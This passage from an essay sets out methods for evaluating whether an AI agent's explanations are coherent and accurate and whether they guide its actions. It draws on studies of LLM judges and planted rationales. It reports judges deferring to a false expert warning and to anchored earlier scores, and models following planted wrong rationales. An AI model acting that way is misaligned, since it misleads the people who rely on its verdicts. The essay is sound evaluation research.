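Their study tests none of the three conditions. A mark beside a tool gives no reasons, so it can't be coherent or incoherent in the relevant sense. It may be correct about what the task requires, but it doesn't name a cause of events in the world or of the agent's decision. The model also made the judgement in a separate run, so it had no access to it when it acted. We therefore can't tell from a match that the judgement guided the action, or from a mismatch what went wrong. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) finds that gaps between knowing and doing cause most of the errors of every strong system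 it tested, but traces these gaps to several different failures, including distraction by irrelevant cues.

### Keeping the verdicts independent

Joint counts are misleading if one verdict has influenced another. For example, a judge who believes a diagnosis may be lenient about its logic, which would make coherence and accuracy seem more closely related than they are.

A case in *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) shows how this could happen. Two models described the same breast scan as normal. One then classified it as normal, which followed from its description but was wrong. The other correctly classified it as needing follow-up images, contradicting its own description. A coherence judge who knew the correct category might well prefer the second explanation.

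The simplest precaution is to use a separate judge for each condition and hide the other verdicts. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, seven of eight models scored identical texts lower when the prompt presented them as revisions with a low earlier score. In a classification task, a judge shown a wrong earlier label switched to it in 10% of the cases it would otherwise have got right. Even a judge that can inspect the evidence may defer to someone else's opinion. In one example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly, but marked the work as failed after reading a false warning from a supposed expert.

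*When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) includes a useful template for the coherence judge's prompt. The researchers tell the judge to ignore factual accuracy, and they withhold the model's name, the experimental condition and any previous score. Their prompt mainly covers whether the language is clear and connected, so the evaluator should also ask the judge to check whether each step follows logically. The judge may see the chosen action, because the action has to fit the diagnosis, but not the action's result. Guidance and success hardly need a judge, because a program can measure guidance by counting the agent's choices and success by timing the code, without receiving the explanation.

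The evaluator also has to decide what counts as a pass before she sees any results, because otherwise she can move borderline episodes into whichever row she expected. For example, she might require that cache misses fall by at least half, that changing the reason lowers the rate of the original choice by at least 30 points more than a neutral edit does, and that the program runs at least 5% faster.

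*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) shows both the value of this rule and its limits. The study measured the *halo effect*, in which a general impression influences every separate score, in language models that grade essays. The models' average exceeded a human baseline by 0.116, just over the 0.10 threshold set in advance. With a result that close, a threshold chosen afterwards could have supported either conclusion. But the baseline came from a different scoring scheme, and setting the threshold in advance could not correct for that. When people and models used the same scheme, no model showed more of the effect than the more affected of the two human raters, so replacing the models with people would not remove it.

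### Varying one condition at a time

Even reliable counts of how often the results occur together don't show why they do. For example, programs that are easy to diagnose may also be easy to speed up. To separate the conditions, the evaluator can supply the explanation herself and change one condition at a time.

To test the effect of accuracy, she writes two accounts of similar length, one blaming cache misses and the other blaming slow disk reads. Neither recommends an action, and a judge who doesn't know which is true confirms that they are equally coherent. She then prepares a set of programs, half slowed by cache misses and half by the disk, and gives the agent each account for each program. Each account is true for half of the programs and false for the rest, so its wording can't explain a difference in results between true and false accounts.

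| Condition varied | First version | Second version | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Cache account, program limited by the cache | Cache account, program limited by the disk | The text and when the agent receives it |
| Coherence | False account | The same false account with a contradiction added | The program and when the agent receives the text |
| Guidance | Account given before the choice | The same account given after the choice | The text and the program |

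She varies coherence among false accounts because, by her strict standard, making a true account incoherent would also make it inaccurate.

For comparison, the evaluator needs runs in which the agent receives no account. If the agent ignores the accounts, it will choose the same settings as in those runs. If it follows whatever account it receives, it will tend to choose the matching remedy, whether the account is true or false. An agent that checks accounts against its measurements will follow mainly the true ones and should succeed most often.

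*Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) uses a similar design for exam-style questions. A Qwen model received advice with a true rationale, a false one, an unrelated one or none. The unrelated rationale was about as long as the false one, to rule out length alone as the cause of the false one's effect. The researchers also had another model check 827 candidate questions, and it disagreed with the official answer on 11% of them. The evaluator should likewise check that her "true" account is true, which is easier if she planted the cause herself. *What Do Rationales Communicate?* (2026) adds a harmless paraphrase as a control.

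Testing only false rationales can mislead. In *Agentic Critical Training*, training reduced the share of choices in which a model followed a planted wrong rationale from 82% to 28%. The model may have become better at spotting bad reasons or just less responsive to planted text. Testing planted *true* rationales as well would have separated these two possibilities. The model's own reasoning still had some influence, since removing it lowered accuracy from 86.5% to 80.75%.

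The evaluator should also measure the conditions she did not set out to change. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), 38 models answered graduate economics questions, some with an irrelevant passage added. The passage lowered the answers' accuracy but not their coherence. The evaluator can also vary success, as Nakayashiki did by assigning good or bad outcomes to scripted decisions regardless of whether the decision was the better one.

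### What each profile licenses

A user who only wants to trust the agent's actions in familiar situations can rely on the success column, whatever the profile. The three conditions matter for the other uses.

| Profile | Using the diagnosis | Predicting the action from the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent, accurate and guiding | Yes | Yes |
| Coherent and accurate only | Yes | No |
| Coherent and guiding only | No | Yes, including the mistakes it leads to |
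| Coherent only | No | No |
| Incoherent but guiding | No | Only after testing which of its claims the agent follows |
| None of the three | No | No |

An engineer can use an accurate diagnosis even if the agent ignored it. She can use it to redesign the program's data, or apply it on another machine after checking that the problem has the same cause there.

Predicting what the agent will do requires different evidence, especially when conditions change. Suppose the program moves to a machine with a larger cache. If the agent's explanations usually guide its actions, the user can read its new diagnosis and expect it to act accordingly, whether or not the diagnosis is right. To predict its actions before it writes anything, she needs evidence about what causes its decisions, such as how its choice changes with the miss rate.

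A good record in familiar conditions isn't enough to predict what an agent will do in new ones. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) considers an agent that chooses the best action according to its internal model of the world. If the agent is right about the effects of its decisions in the environment where people have observed it, its choices there are predictable in principle. Its choices in a new environment may not be, because its beliefs about that environment could be wrong in ways that its past behaviour didn't reveal.

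Each profile describes an episode that the evaluator has already tested, but a user usually has a new explanation to judge. If her task resembles the tested ones, the joint counts give her a starting estimate. Of the 180 coherent explanations in the invented example, 100 were accurate (56%), 110 guided the action (61%) and 60 met both conditions (33%). Of the 118 coherent explanations followed by a successful action, 77 were accurate. Success therefore raises the chance of accuracy only to 65%, so an engineer who needs the diagnosis should still test it.
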